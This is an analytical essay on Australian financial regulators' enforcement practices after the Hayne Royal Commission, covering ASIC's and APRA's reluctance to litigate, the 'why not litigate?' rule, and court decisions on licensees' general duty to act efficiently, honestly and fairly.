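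Another duty, the "sole purpose test" in section 62, did carry a penalty. It requires trustees to run a fund for purposes such as paying benefits on retirement or death. APRA could have sought penalties and compensation for a breach, and conceded that it could have given more weight to the benefits of doing so. It had relied on the test to make some trustees restructure or leave certain businesses. But the test did not cover everything that harmed members. APRA read it as permitting a trustee's normal activities, so a trustee might charge too much and still pass.

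APRA also argued that a breach of the best-interests duty was hard to prove. Higher fees might pay for better service. Advertising with members' money might attract new members and lower the cost per member. A sensible investment strategy might produce poor returns, and a reckless one might do well for years. Trustees also had to consider all the members together. If a fund paid an insurance claim to someone who was not entitled to it, that person would gain at the other members' expense.

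These points are all true, but they are reasons to choose cases carefully more than reasons to bring none. Courts often judge whether a trustee acted in the beneficiaries' interests, and they can allow for decisions that were reasonable at the time. Without cases, trustees had only APRA's views to guide them on the limits of their duties.

APRA also raised a practical concern that trustees, who had to report their own breaches, would do so less promptly if every report brought a sanction. Hayne's evidence suggests that large firms had not reported promptly under lenient treatment either, but it cannot show whether a stricter regulator would have received fewer reports. Hayne also did not ask for a sanction in every case.

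The cost of litigation was a more serious difficulty because fund members, whom the action was meant to protect, might end up paying for their trustee's misconduct. The rules for government litigants also required APRA to avoid legal proceedings where possible. And APRA warned that losing in court may make a regulator look weaker, so that firms take its other threats less seriously.

APRA's *Enforcement Strategy Review* (2019) traces the agency's caution partly to its defeats after HIH, a large insurer, failed in 2001. APRA lost several proceedings, and some of its decisions were overturned, including disqualifications of former HIH directors. The global financial crisis then made good working relationships with firms seem more valuable. When regulators later turned to culture and governance, APRA hesitated again. Like ASIC, it found standards of behaviour harder to enforce than numerical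 rules, because deciding whether a firm had breached them took much more judgment.

John Lonsdale, another of APRA's deputy chairs, led the review with advice from a panel of three outsiders. The reviewers concluded that APRA's willingness to use its formal powers had been "too low". They found that some risks had gone unaddressed for too long, and that supervisors had spent time in long discussions about fixing problems when they could have been working to prevent them. These findings weaken the claim that private persuasion is always quicker.

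The review also casts doubt on whether prudential regulators must be reluctant to enforce. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority had said it would sometimes use formal powers early "and not merely as a last resort". The main American supervisor of national banks had a policy of acting well before a bank's weaknesses affected its finances. These stated policies do not prove that either agency followed them, but they do show that APRA's reticence was a choice about how to supervise.

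### Why settlement became the habit

The weakness of the penalties accounts for part of ASIC's record, though not for its use of infringement notices.

ASIC's workload may also explain why it settled. James Shipton, ASIC's chair, told Hayne that the mis-selling of add-on insurance, which lenders sold alongside loans and credit cards, affected many thousands of consumers across the industry, and spoke of "an overwhelming amount of work". A regulator with so many statutes to enforce might well settle one case to get on to the next. Hayne accepted that the size of ASIC's remit was a reason to doubt whether ASIC could change, but he did not think its remit had caused the problem. He agreed with the Treasury that a broad remit is manageable if the agency has strong leadership and enough money and staff.

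Whether ASIC had enough money is harder to judge. Hayne noted in the interim report, with some irony according to The New Daily, that ASIC assigned 70% of its regulatory resources to surveillance and enforcement. But that figure includes much besides litigation, and a court case against a major bank can use up money that would pay for many smaller matters. Hayne wrote that ASIC would need "a stable and appropriate level of funding", and APRA told him it would need more money to investigate and litigate more.

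Some critics suspected regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Hayne took the danger seriously, though he did not find that the banks had captured ASIC. He quoted Malcolm Sparrow, an American scholar of regulation, who argued that an agency with "an unconditional preference for negotiated compliance" is open to capture. Hayne insisted that financial firms were not ASIC's "clients". The material before him included an invitation with the word "Reset" in its title, for a June 2018 meeting between ASIC and AMP executives.

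He worried that regulators could be captured without anyone being corrupt. Officials who deal with a firm every week may give it too much credit for past good conduct and explain away signs that would alarm a stranger. This is plausible, and it would be very difficult to detect from outside, since the officials themselves might be unaware of it.

Hayne's main explanation was that ASIC had a "deeply entrenched culture of negotiating outcomes". He wrote that its starting point appeared to have been "How can this be resolved by agreement?" ASIC's written policies had not prevented stronger action, so he concluded that rewriting them would matter only if it changed what ASIC did. ASIC replied that it accepted that its enforcement priorities and practices had to change, particularly for large institutions. Hayne maintained his view in the final report.

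Hayne reasoned largely by elimination. ASIC had the powers, the policy allowed it to use them, and better leadership could have managed the workload, so the remaining cause was the way its people habitually worked. But those habits also had causes. APRA's grew partly out of lost cases and a financial crisis. ASIC's may have grown out of weak penalties, tight budgets and unsuccessful litigation, in which case better penalties and more money would also help change the culture. Hayne also suspected that in some past cases ASIC had not thought carefully enough about which breach it was alleging and which facts would prove it. If so, ASIC lacked skill as much as will, and an agency that prepares cases badly has a sensible reason to prefer settling them.

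Hayne's diagnosis explained why he was wary of ASIC's promises to reform itself. ASIC had recently created a layer of executive directors below its commissioners, and he noted that it had filled every post from its existing senior staff without letting anyone else apply.

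## "Why not litigate?": the rule and the argument for it

Hayne wanted ASIC officials dealing with a breach to ask first why the matter should stay out of court. They had been starting with how to resolve it by agreement, which assumes that there will be an agreement. ASIC adopted Hayne's question as "why not litigate?", and the phrase has caused some confusion, partly because he and ASIC meant slightly different things by it.

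### Two versions of the rule

Hayne first stated his version of the rule in his interim report of September 2018, in passages reproduced in *Hayne says banks have corporate watchdog in the bag* (West, 2018). When ASIC learns of misconduct, it should ask whether it can make a case that the firm broke the law. If it can, it should ask why suing would not be in the public interest. Hayne wrote that if ASIC has "a reasonable prospect of proving contravention", the starting point must be that a court should determine the consequences. He called these ideas "hardly novel", since Australia's criminal prosecutors already asked the same two questions. He repeated the rule almost unchanged in the final report.

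Under Hayne's rule, officials who want to settle must give a public reason for keeping the matter out of court. They may still negotiate, before or after ASIC sues. But the Financial Services Royal Commission insisted that ASIC first decide what it wants from the negotiation, as distinct from what it thinks the firm will give.

ASIC adopted its own version in October 2018. Hughes explained in August 2019 that ASIC asks "why not litigate?" once it believes that a breach is more likely than not and that the facts show pursuing the matter would be in the public interest. Shipton (2019) had given the same test that May in *ASIC Annual Forum 2019*.

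The two versions set different thresholds for the evidence. Hayne's depends on whether ASIC has a reasonable prospect of success in court, which may be less than an even chance, while ASIC's depends on what ASIC itself believes happened. Hayne also pointed out that the government's litigation rules let an agency sue when its prospects are uncertain, if its lawyers advise in writing that it has reasonable grounds. Those grounds might include an industry-wide problem or a need to clarify the law.

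The more important difference is where the public interest comes in. Hayne's rule has ASIC go to court unless the public interest is against it, whereas ASIC's version requires officials to find that the public interest favours pursuing the matter before they ask "why not litigate?" If "pursuing" means suing, as Hughes seemed to intend, the first step already answers most of that question, and an official who prefers to settle can stop at that step without explaining why. Hughes compared the public interest test to the federal prosecutor's policy, which lists more than 20 factors. One is whether effective alternatives to prosecution are available, which a determined official could use to justify nearly any settlement.

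In practice ASIC may have been stricter than this wording suggests. According to MinterEllison's *Additional powers (and funding) for ASIC rather than a narrower remit* (2018), ASIC introduced an interim measure that year under which the chair of its Enforcement Committee reviewed every decision to proceed other than by litigation. Those who favoured settling therefore had to justify it, as Hayne wanted.

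Neither version means "litigate first" or "litigate everything", labels that Hughes and Shipton rejected. Hughes said that taking every matter to court would be impractical and would ignore ASIC's discretion. Daniel Crennan, then an ASIC deputy chair, called the phrase "no more than a tool", according to Professional Planner's *ASIC deputy chair explains ‘why not litigate?’ policy* (2019). But he also linked it to a broader shift from protective measures towards punitive ones, so firms had some reason to see it as a threat.

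Hayne raised the idea, but ASIC seems to have supplied the phrase "why not litigate?". Hayne had posed the question at greater length in his interim report. In its written reply, ASIC agreed with the Commission that "why not litigate?" was a proper starting point, and Shipton used the phrase in his evidence in November 2018 (Allens, 2018). In 2019 he called it "our own strategic construct". Hayne used it in his final report as the question that ASIC had accepted it must ask, though he left it out of Recommendation 6.2.

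### One case, two starting points

A hypothetical case shows where the decisions differ. A large bank sells a home loan package that promises to waive a $100 annual fee. Because of a coding error, it charges 40,000 customers the fee anyway for three years, a total of $12 million. Complaints staff notice after six months and tell a manager, but nobody fixes the error for another two and a half years. The bank then reports itself to ASIC, describes the matter as a systems problem and offers to repay everyone with interest.

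An ASIC team that begins with "How can this be resolved by agreement?" will spend most of its time on the bank's offer, asking whether the bank has found all the customers, how it will calculate the interest and how soon it will pay. The team may obtain an independent reviewer and an undertaking acknowledging ASIC's concerns. It has little reason to find out what the manager did about the complaints, because the answer would not change the repayment. The customers get their money back, but the bank loses little beyond its administrative costs, and nobody learns whether ignoring the complaints breached the general duty.

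A team that begins with "Why not litigate?" has to work out what it would allege. Hayne wrote that a regulator must know what case it seeks to make and be able to prove the facts and show how they amount to a breach of the law. The team would start with the bank's own breach report as its first document in evidence. It might allege a false representation about the waiver and a breach of the general duty over the complaints, so it would ask for the complaint files and interview the manager.

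The bank can repay customers in the meantime, but it cannot avoid the case by doing so. Hayne wrote that ASIC should not treat breaches as "bargaining chips" for getting customers repaid. If the bank held back compensation, the court could take that into account when setting the penalty, and ASIC could question whether the bank was fit to keep its licence. The team would then look for a public-interest reason not to sue, and would struggle to find one because the bank is so large and had ignored a warning for so long.

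If the error instead affected 200 customers for three weeks, and the bank found and fixed it without prompting, both teams would probably keep the matter out of court. The starting points produce different results mainly when a breach is serious and the firm is co-operative.

Hayne's version and ASIC's can lead to different decisions if the evidence changes. Suppose the complaint files are incomplete, and ASIC's staff think it slightly more likely than not that the bank complied with the general duty. Under ASIC's test they would never get to ask "Why not litigate?", but under Hayne's approach they might still sue if a ruling on how banks must handle complaints would help the rest of the industry.

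### Enforcing the law on the public's behalf

Hayne's argument starts from the fact that ASIC sues on behalf of the public. A person who sues a bank over a lost deposit owns the claim, and so may drop it for any reason or none. Parliament decides what the law is and what follows from a breach, so a regulator that waives those consequences needs a reason that the public could accept. Hayne did not think convenience was a good enough reason for ASIC, though it might be for a private plaintiff.

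But Parliament also created infringement notices and enforceable undertakings, so ASIC is carrying out Parliament's wishes when it uses those too. The argument therefore shows only that ASIC owes an explanation when it chooses something milder than litigation, not that litigation is the only legitimate response. Hayne accepted that prosecutors sometimes have good public reasons not to proceed, and he asked ASIC to follow the same discipline.

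ASIC must also follow the "model litigant" rules, which APRA had cited as a reason to avoid court. Gadens' *The Model Litigant post the Hayne Royal Commission* (2019) asked whether ASIC was now "walking a tightrope". Hayne saw no conflict, because a regulator may sue whenever it has a proper basis and can keep negotiating after suing.

### Deterrence

Hayne next claimed that adequate deterrence of misconduct "depends upon visible public denunciation and punishment". Other firms cannot learn from a private settlement, and a firm that only gives back what it took has little to fear from being caught. His main evidence was the long negotiation over fees for no service.

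The evidence for this claim is thin. Hastie (2018) reported in *ASIC concedes it doesn’t know how to deter misconduct* that ASIC had told the Commission there was not enough evidence on how to prevent misconduct in the industry. At about the same time, ASIC adopted a policy that depends on deterrence.

Penalising a company may also miss the people who made the decisions. The shareholders bear the cost, many of whom will have known nothing about the misconduct. In *Keynote address at AICD Fellows Victorian Division Event*, Price (2019) quoted the old complaint that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned". Price and Hughes, both ASIC commissioners, answered that ASIC should proceed against the responsible officers as well as the company where appropriate, and that directors care about their reputations.

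There is a better reason to think that public enforcement matters in banking in particular. Shipton (2018), in *Parliamentary Joint Committee on Corporations and Financial Services*, drew on Hayne's interim report to argue that the usual market deterrents are missing, because competition is weak and large institutions do not much fear collapse. A restaurant that cheats its customers may lose them, but a major bank can cheat thousands of people and remain profitable, so the regulator is the main source of discipline. This does not prove that court cases deter better than large negotiated payments would, but the alternative before Hayne was a few small notices, and those are unlikely to have deterred anyone.

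### Capture and the enforcement pyramid

Hayne also worried that if every breach leads to negotiation, managers may come to see compliance as voluntary and obey only the rules they find "commercially acceptable". Sparrow, whose warning about capture Hayne had adopted, also wrote that companies quickly exploit any softening by a regulator, and that social norms restrain complex organisations less than they restrain individuals.

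Free, Kingsford Smith and Harris, in *In defence of ASIC*, objected that enforcement outside the courts "does not mean capture or weakness". They are right that a settlement alone is not evidence of capture, and a regulator that is plainly ready to sue may get very good terms. But Hayne's point was about a preference for settling whatever the firm has done. A bank that knows ASIC will settle anyway has no reason to offer much.

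The same reasoning answers most of the concern about the enforcement pyramid. ASIC defended the pyramid in its reply to the interim report, quoting Braithwaite's view that applying the most severe sanctions every time would be "unaffordable, unworkable and counterproductive". LSJ's *Why not litigate?* asks whether Hayne's approach "up-ends" the pyramid by starting near the top, or "re-boots" it by correcting how ASIC had applied it.

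The second reading fits Hayne's text better, because he left minor failings near the base of the pyramid. ASIC conceded that the pyramid only works if a regulator shows that it will use severe sanctions on serious or repeat offenders. Still, Hayne's rule changes the order of decisions, because ASIC must consider court at the outset, before a co-operative firm has had much chance to persuade it not to litigate.

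### The costs of suing and of settling

Hayne accepted that litigation is slow and expensive, and that the regulator may lose. But he argued that settling also has disadvantages, which are harder to see. Negotiation may take as long as a trial, and if a settlement deters nobody, the community is harmed by the next round of misconduct.

Not litigating also leaves the law uncertain, which does the most harm with evaluative provisions such as the general duty, whose words give limited guidance until judges apply them to facts. Hughes said that ASIC would keep pursuing cases where the law was unclear, and mentioned two that it had recently lost: the High Court case against Kobelt and a case over Westpac's lending checks, which Justice Perram of the Federal Court dismissed in August 2019. Even these defeats showed ASIC what the existing law did not prohibit, at least on those facts, and it could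 then ask the government to change the law. But if a regulator loses too many such cases, firms will stop taking its threats seriously.

Hayne thought careful preparation would reduce the risk of losing. He urged ASIC to choose the provision that best captured what the firm had done, and to build the case on a few critical facts. His example was the add-on insurance work that had looked overwhelming to ASIC. He described the essential misconduct as selling people insurance they could not claim on. Once investigators have described the misconduct that simply, they can decide which documents they need and what results they are working towards.

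Precision saves time, but ASIC still needs funding to litigate. ASIC warned in its reply that a major shift towards court action would probably require a permanent increase in resources. In October 2018 Shipton told a parliamentary committee that Hong Kong's financial regulators were three times the size of Australia's, after adjusting for the size of the industry. The government later gave ASIC $404 million over four years. It also gave the federal prosecutor $41.6 million for ASIC's cases and increased the Federal Court's funding. Price said in October 2019 that, with this funding and the new penalties, some of ASIC's past reasons for not suing had diminished.

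Money was a fair objection to the old practice but only a partial objection to the new rule, because the rule leaves ASIC free to choose its cases. Hayne did not give a way to compare one large case with the 50 smaller matters that the same staff might have finished. He could say that settling has hidden disadvantages, but nobody had measured them.

### Would firms stop co-operating?

Several parties told ASIC that firms would become less open if every conversation might end in court. The worry is somewhat plausible. APRA had raised a similar concern about its trustees, and Hayne expected ASIC to use breach reports as evidence against the firms that wrote them, so a firm's lawyers might reasonably advise it to report later and say less.

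Hughes called such a response illegal, illogical and "highly risky". It would often be illegal because firms have a duty to report, and risky because ASIC considers early reporting and co-operation when it chooses what action to bring and which remedies to seek, and promises to give firms credit for co-operation in court. ASIC's reply is stronger for formal reports, which the law requires, than for voluntary help, such as handing over an internal investigation that ASIC has not thought to ask for. Price and Hughes said that merely obeying the law no longer counted as co-operation, which suggests that ASIC valued voluntary help highly and would have been worse off without it.

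ASIC's early figures showed that firms were still reporting breaches. Hughes said in August 2019 that breach reports from financial services licensees had risen by more than 50% in a year and 99% in two years. However, firms were no faster overall at identifying and reporting breaches. A year earlier, ASIC had found that the major banks took more than four and a half years on average to identify an incident that might be a breach, and another 150 days to investigate it before reporting.

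These figures are evidence against the prediction that firms would simply stop reporting, but they cannot show that the new rule made firms more honest. Together, the two percentages imply that reports had already grown by up to a third in the earlier of the two years, which probably ended before ASIC adopted the rule. Hughes speculated that the Commission and ASIC's attention had led firms to disclose past problems they had kept hidden. Banks were slow to find their breaches, so many of the new reports probably concerned conduct from years before. A count of reports also leaves out the breaches that firms kept to themselves, and it doesn't measure how frank firms were once an investigation began.

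### The four parts of Recommendation 6.2

Hayne turned this reasoning into a recommendation with four parts. ASIC should:

- start from the question of whether a court should determine the consequences of a breach;
- use infringement notices mainly for administrative failings, and rarely for provisions that require an evaluative judgment or, beyond administrative failings, against large corporations;
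- take account of deterrence when it decides whether to accept an enforceable undertaking, and of the value of obtaining admissions in one;
- keep enforcement staff as separate as possible from its other contact with the firms it regulates.

Hayne was firmer about undertakings in the body of his report than in the recommendation. In the body, he wrote that ASIC should generally refuse an undertaking over a civil penalty provision unless the firm acknowledged breaching a specific provision. Some firms would refuse to acknowledge a breach, since an admission might help customers sue them. ASIC would then have to go to court or accept less than it had asked for, so its policy on undertakings depends on its willingness to litigate.

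### Why notices suit administrative failings

An infringement notice works well when there is almost nothing to decide, because neither side would gain from a hearing. If a company had to file a return by 31 October and ASIC has not received it, the only question is whether the company has proof of filing. Late returns are also much alike, so a modest sum fixed in advance will usually be about right.

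A notice alleging that an advertisement was misleading requires a judgment about what an ordinary customer would have understood and whether the small print corrected that impression. Reasonable people may disagree, but a firm can pay without anyone independent testing ASIC's view, as AAI did with its four notices.

Payment also stops ASIC from reopening the matter when worse evidence turns up. ASIC already knows nearly everything that matters about a late return when it issues the notice, but it may learn how serious a breach of an evaluative provision was only after a full investigation, which the notice tends to cut short.

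Competitors learn little from such a notice, as the Law Council complained. The Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the government on changes to the law, had criticised the plan to use notices when listed companies failed to keep the market informed. That duty also involves judgment, since a company must decide which information is important enough to disclose. Hayne gave the ban on false and misleading conduct and the insurer's duty of utmost good faith as two further examples of provisions for which notices would "rarely, if ever" be appropriate, and the general duty is at least as open to argument as either of them.

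Hayne had a different reason for limiting notices to large corporations. Even where the breach is clear, a sum that would hurt a small advice firm is trivial for a major bank, which may treat it as a cost of doing business. He still allowed notices for purely administrative failings, such as a bank filing a form late.

Firms had a reasonable argument for keeping notices. A company that disagrees with one can refuse to pay and make ASIC prove its case, so nobody is forced to give up a hearing. A notice may also get a poor advertisement withdrawn within weeks, when a trial would take years. If ASIC gives up notices for these provisions, some minor breaches that do not justify a trial may bring no penalty. Hayne's "rarely" still allows notices in a few such cases, and ASIC can press a firm to correct an advertisement without claiming to have punished it. Losing some minor penalties seems acceptable,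 but only if ASIC takes the serious cases to court.

His recommendation also went against the direction of the penalties bill then before the Senate, which widened the range of provisions for which ASIC could issue notices. Hayne doubted that this expansion had served the public well, but he recommended changing ASIC's policy, not the bill. ASIC would therefore gain a larger power along with advice to use it sparingly, and its later commissioners could decide to use it more.

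### Why enforcement staff should be kept apart

A supervisor needs a working relationship with a firm's managers so that they will speak freely, accept advice and fix problems early. A litigator has to judge the evidence impartially and may have to accuse those same managers of breaking the law. An official who does both jobs may hesitate to sue for fear of losing the relationship. The official may also have already approved the firm's repair plan, in which case recommending a lawsuit would amount to admitting that the plan had failed.

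Hayne feared that supervisors would excuse warning signs without realising it, so reminding them to be objective would not be enough. He wanted different people to make enforcement decisions. He wrote that enforcement staff should deal with a firm only about the particular matter, through the parties' lawyers and with "appropriate formality". They would still negotiate over cases, but they would have no wider relationship with the firm to protect.

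ASIC's internal review reached a similar conclusion. Crennan led the review with help from a senior barrister, a law professor and a deputy commissioner of the federal police (ASIC, 2019). They finished in December 2018 and recommended a separate Office of Enforcement within ASIC, which ASIC set up in 2019. Hayne supported the separation of functions but declined to comment on what role ASIC's commissioners should play in the office.

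Separation makes enforcement staff depend on supervisors for knowledge of the firm, including which managers give straight answers and which problems keep coming back. If supervisors pass this on badly, enforcement staff will start late and miss things. Hayne asked for separation only as far as practicable, and he did not describe how information should move between the two groups.

Hayne was more specific about how ASIC makes final decisions. ASIC had just added a layer of managers below its commissioners, and he warned that every extra layer makes a recommendation harder to challenge. The person who studied the evidence may have had good or poor reasons for judging the conduct unfair, but the person who decides may see only a summary. Nobody can then properly hold the decision-maker to account. The danger is slight for a missed filing date but much greater for an evaluative provision, where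 the reasons for the judgment are most of the case.

In October 2018, ASIC began a programme called Close and Continuous Monitoring, which placed its supervisors inside the four major banks and AMP. By June 2019 they had spent more than 119 days on site and met 425 banking staff, according to Hughes. The programme might help ASIC find problems early, but Hayne thought this sort of regular contact could cloud an official's judgment. It therefore gave ASIC more reason to keep its litigators separate from its supervisors.

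### The agency Hayne considered

Hayne considered going further and moving civil penalty cases from ASIC to a specialist civil enforcement agency, which would have worked much like a criminal prosecutor. ASIC would have investigated and, once the evidence reached a set threshold, sent a brief to the new agency, which would have decided whether to sue. ASIC would have kept its licensing powers and other tools.

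The new agency's lawyers would have become expert in an increasingly technical area. The pending bill alone would add 37 civil penalty provisions to the Corporations Act and 11 to other financial statutes. Firms would also have found it harder to influence the decision to sue, because the people making it would have had no regular dealings with them.

Hayne nevertheless decided against it. He was unsure how losing such an important tool would affect the rest of ASIC's work. The pyramid suggests that a supervisor's warnings would probably carry less weight if somebody else decided whether to act on them. Responsibility would also have been divided. If a strong case did not succeed, ASIC could have blamed the agency's lawyers, who could have blamed ASIC's brief. ASIC had already warned, in arguing against a separate regulator, that creating one might confuse roles and accountability.

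His more important reason was that ASIC had admitted its enforcement culture must change, and he thought it should have time to show that it could. Hayne was treating ASIC somewhat as a regulator following the pyramid would treat a firm that promises to reform, relying on persuasion but keeping a heavier sanction in reserve. He wanted someone to monitor ASIC's progress closely. If ASIC still did not enforce its laws sufficiently over the coming years, or if its enormous remit weakened its ability to litigate, he wanted the government to reconsider the separate agency.

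## What the courts say the duty requires

To answer "why not litigate?" about the general duty, an official has to predict how a judge will read "efficiently, honestly and fairly". The phrase is older than the Corporations Act, and judges have been interpreting it since the 1980s. Few firms have fought a case on it to judgment. Two major banks did in 2022, and ASIC got much less than it had asked for.

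### One standard or three

The usual starting point is *Story v National Companies and Securities Commission*, a 1988 decision of Justice Young in the Supreme Court of New South Wales. An earlier securities law allowed the regulator to take away a dealer's licence if the dealer had not acted efficiently, honestly and fairly. Young thought that the three words could conflict. He gave the example of a police officer who might control crime most efficiently by shooting suspects on sight, but not fairly. He therefore read the words as one compound standard, under which a dealer must be efficient with due regard to honesty and fairness, and likewise for the other two. Lawyers call this the "compendious" reading.

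In 2012 Justice Foster of the Federal Court adopted Young's reading in the Camelot Derivatives case and set out what each word contributes. Judges still repeat his list, most recently in the Federal Court's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Netwealth Investments Limited* (2026). "Efficiently" means that the firm is competent and its work achieves what it should, and has little to do with speed or low cost. Conduct can fail the "honestly" requirement if it is morally wrong in a commercial sense, even if it is not a crime. Together, "honestly" and "fairly" describe a firm that is ethically sound as well as truthful. A firm falls short if it performs below the reasonable standard the public is entitled to expect.

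The choice between one standard and three matters most when a firm is competent and truthful but treats customers unfairly. Suppose an insurer charges loyal customers more than new ones for the same cover, and says so in its documents. If the section contains three separate duties, ASIC only has to show that the pricing is unfair. If it contains a single duty, the insurer can ask the judge to weigh its openness and business reasons alongside the unfairness, though serious unfairness might still be enough to breach the duty.

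### Westpac's telephone campaign

The compound reading was questioned in a case about superannuation. In 2014 two Westpac companies invited customers of their BT-branded funds to move savings from other funds into BT. They wrote to customers about the benefits, offered a free search for other accounts, and then telephoned. CommBar Matters' *Not so super(annuation)*, a barristers' case note, reports that callers tried to get the customer to commit before the call ended. Westpac contacted more than 95,000 customers and gained over $646 million in funds from them.

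Moving a pension account can be a mistake, because the customer may lose insurance attached to the old account or pay higher fees in the new one. Westpac did not suggest that customers think about the decision or take advice. ASIC sued over calls to 15 customers. Its two main claims were that Westpac's callers had given personal advice, which takes account of the customer's own circumstances and carries stricter duties, and that Westpac had breached the general duty.

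Justice Gleeson of the Federal Court decided in December 2018 that the advice was only general, but that Westpac had breached the general duty. In October 2019 three judges of the Full Federal Court unanimously allowed ASIC's appeal and held that the advice was personal. According to ASIC (2019), they also dismissed Westpac's cross-appeal, upholding the finding that it had breached the general duty. One of them, Justice O'Bryan, wrote that Westpac had "pursued its own self-interest and disregarded the best interests of its customers".

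The judges did not have to decide whether the duty sets one standard or three, since Westpac had breached it on either reading. But O'Bryan doubted Young's approach. He saw no inherent conflict between efficiency, honesty and fairness, and thought the words, in their ordinary meaning, required a licensee to meet all three duties at once. His view did not bind later judges, but it came from an appeal court and gave ASIC a respectable argument that unfairness alone breaches the section.

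Chief Justice Allsop said that Parliament had written a social and commercial norm in abstract terms, to be applied to whatever conduct the evidence revealed. In his view, judges should therefore look at the substance of what a firm did, and should not treat phrases from earlier judgments as rules that replace the words of the Act. Justice Derrington later quoted him at length on this in the National Australia Bank case.

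Law firms thought the decision had large consequences. HSF Kramer's *To infinity and beyond* (2019) described it as a practical application of Hayne's six norms, particularly the norms of fairness and of providing services fit for purpose. The comparison is reasonable, but the conduct dated from 2014, and the judges were applying a section that Parliament had enacted long before Hayne wrote his report. If the campaign violated Hayne's norms, that supports his claim that the existing duty covered them.

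Westpac appealed to the High Court only on personal advice, as the catchwords in the High Court of Australia's *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd & Anor v. Australian Securities and Investments Commission* indicate. The court dismissed the appeal in February 2021 without ruling on the general duty, so it has not chosen between Young's reading and O'Bryan's. O'Bryan made final orders that August in the case, which ASIC had filed in 2016.

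### Fairness to the firm as well

Less than six months after the Full Court's decision, Justice Beach returned to the compound reading in ASIC's case against AGM Markets. AGM held the licence under which it and two other companies sold risky derivatives to ordinary investors. Account managers pressed inexperienced customers to deposit more money, and many lost heavily. Beach found that AGM had breached the general duty and other laws.

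His reasons limited how far ASIC could rely on the word "fairly". In a passage that later judges have quoted, he objected to taking one word out of a composite phrase and reading it "asymmetrically in favour of an investor". According to HSF Kramer's *The fairness doctrine* (2020), he held that fairness takes account of the licensee's interests as well as the consumer's. A bank may charge for its services and refuse a bad loan without being unfair. This did not help AGM, because a firm has no legitimate interest in pressing people into trades they do not understand. The licensee's interests would matter more in the case of the insurer that charges loyal customers extra.

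Beach also decided two points in ASIC's favour. ASIC does not have to show that the firm broke some other legal duty, because the section itself creates the obligation. A firm can also breach the duty without intending to, because the test is generally objective, though evidence of intention may sometimes help.

Trial judges have mostly followed Beach on the compound reading. In the Netwealth case, McEvoy listed decisions from 2016 to 2025 that applied Foster's principles, but the principles have been tested less thoroughly than the length of that list suggests. Netwealth and ASIC had agreed on them before the hearing, so nobody argued for O'Bryan's alternative. Derrington noted in 2022 that there was "some suggestion to the contrary", but neither side in his case asked him to resolve it.

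### National Australia Bank's payment fees

That case, the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v National Australia Bank Limited* (2022), concerned small fees that the bank had no right to charge. Customers could ask NAB staff to set up a recurring payment, such as a monthly transfer to a home loan. The fee was $1.80 or $5.30 for each payment, and some payments were exempt. Staff set the fee by selecting a code in the bank's system. If they selected the wrong code, the system repeated the wrong fee with every payment until somebody corrected it by hand.

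Between July 2007 and February 2019 NAB overcharged customers on at least 1.6 million transactions. Nobody routinely checked the codes when staff entered them, and until July 2018 the bank had no way of detecting a wrong one. The problem came to light in October 2016. By January 2017 NAB knew that it was taking money it had no right to, and it kept charging while it investigated. In May 2017 officers suggested waiving all such fees. NAB began repaying customers in July 2018 but did not waive the fees until February 2019.

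Derrington, who later decided the FIIG case, dealt separately with three claims under the general duty. The simplest was that the bank breached the duty by charging a fee it was not entitled to. He rejected this because he thought Parliament could hardly have meant to penalise a bank for every typing error. Even the long period of overcharging did not prove a breach by itself.

ASIC's second claim was that NAB lacked adequate systems. Derrington agreed on the facts. NAB pointed out that only 2.61% of the fees were wrong, but he replied that this was more than one in fifty, and that such extensive and lasting errors plainly revealed inadequate systems. ASIC still lost because of how it had worded the claim. It had alleged that NAB needed systems to "ensure" that wrongful charging did not occur, which Derrington took to mean that no customer would ever be overcharged. A claim that NAB should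 have had systems to prevent systemic overcharging would have fitted his findings, but ASIC had not made it.

ASIC did establish its third claim, that NAB breached the duty by continuing to charge the fees from January 2017 to July 2018 without warning customers. Derrington had already found this conduct unconscionable, which is harder to prove, so the bank had not done everything necessary for efficient, honest and fair service. He held that once a bank knows it is wrongly taking customers' money, it has to act with appropriate urgency.

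He also rejected NAB's argument that a service ends once the bank has made the payment, and that the duty therefore does not cover slow repayment of wrong fees. He held that a service includes putting right what went wrong with it. ASIC can use this reasoning to challenge the drawn-out remediation that Hayne had complained about, although the systems claim in this case still failed.

The orders nevertheless contained a declaration only of unconscionable conduct, not of a breach of the general duty. Derrington thought it undesirable to hold NAB liable several times for the same conduct, and he asked ASIC to consider whether to pursue every claim. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v National Australia Bank Limited (No 2)* (2023), he ordered the bank to pay $2.1 million, the maximum available, and called it "wholly inadequate". ASIC had argued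 that each of 74,593 wrong charges was a separate contravention, which would have put the maximum above $130 billion. A declaration under the general duty would not have increased the penalty, because the conduct ended before breaches of that duty carried one.

### Why ASIC lost against Commonwealth Bank

Three weeks after the first NAB judgment, Justice Downes dismissed a similar case entirely. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2022) concerned a monthly account fee of between $4 and $6. The bank had promised to waive it for several groups, including students, people under 21 and customers who deposited enough each month. From June 2010 to September 2019 it wrongly charged the fee at least seven million times, to about 966,000 customers. It collected around $48 million this way and later paid out about $64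 million, mostly to those customers, with the rest going to charity.

The bank accepted that these errors should not have happened, but denied that they broke the law. It had logged 30 incidents over nine years, and ASIC sued over 29 of them. ASIC accepted that each time the bank found a problem, it investigated the cause, fixed the problem, and repaid customers where it could.

Downes held that the duty concerns what a firm does beforehand, so a failed waiver did not in itself show that the bank had omitted a necessary step. ASIC had to identify such a step and had not. It argued that the systems were inadequate, but it called no expert witness and offered no comparison with another bank. Downes reasoned that although a wrong charge shows that something failed, it does not establish what was wrong with the system, or when.

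The closest ASIC came to naming a step the bank had missed was an "appropriate review" of all the waivers. Its barrister said the need to check whether the system applied them would be obvious even to a lay person. Kate Crous, the executive in charge of everyday banking, gave evidence that such a review was not practical. She said the waivers ran through a partly manual network of systems and depended on facts about each customer that changed from month to month. The errors had different causes, so investigating one would not necessarily have revealed another. ASIC did not challenge this evidence.

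Downes also relied on the error rate. The bank had correctly waived the fee about 610 million times, so it failed to waive it about 1% of the time it should have. The systems "operated as intended almost all of the time". This is accurate, but the error rate is higher as a share of the fees charged. The bank charged the fee about 215 million times in all, and if seven million of those charges were wrong, it had no right to roughly one fee in every 30. Neither figure measures what a competent bank would have achieved, and ASIC had failed to supply evidence of that.

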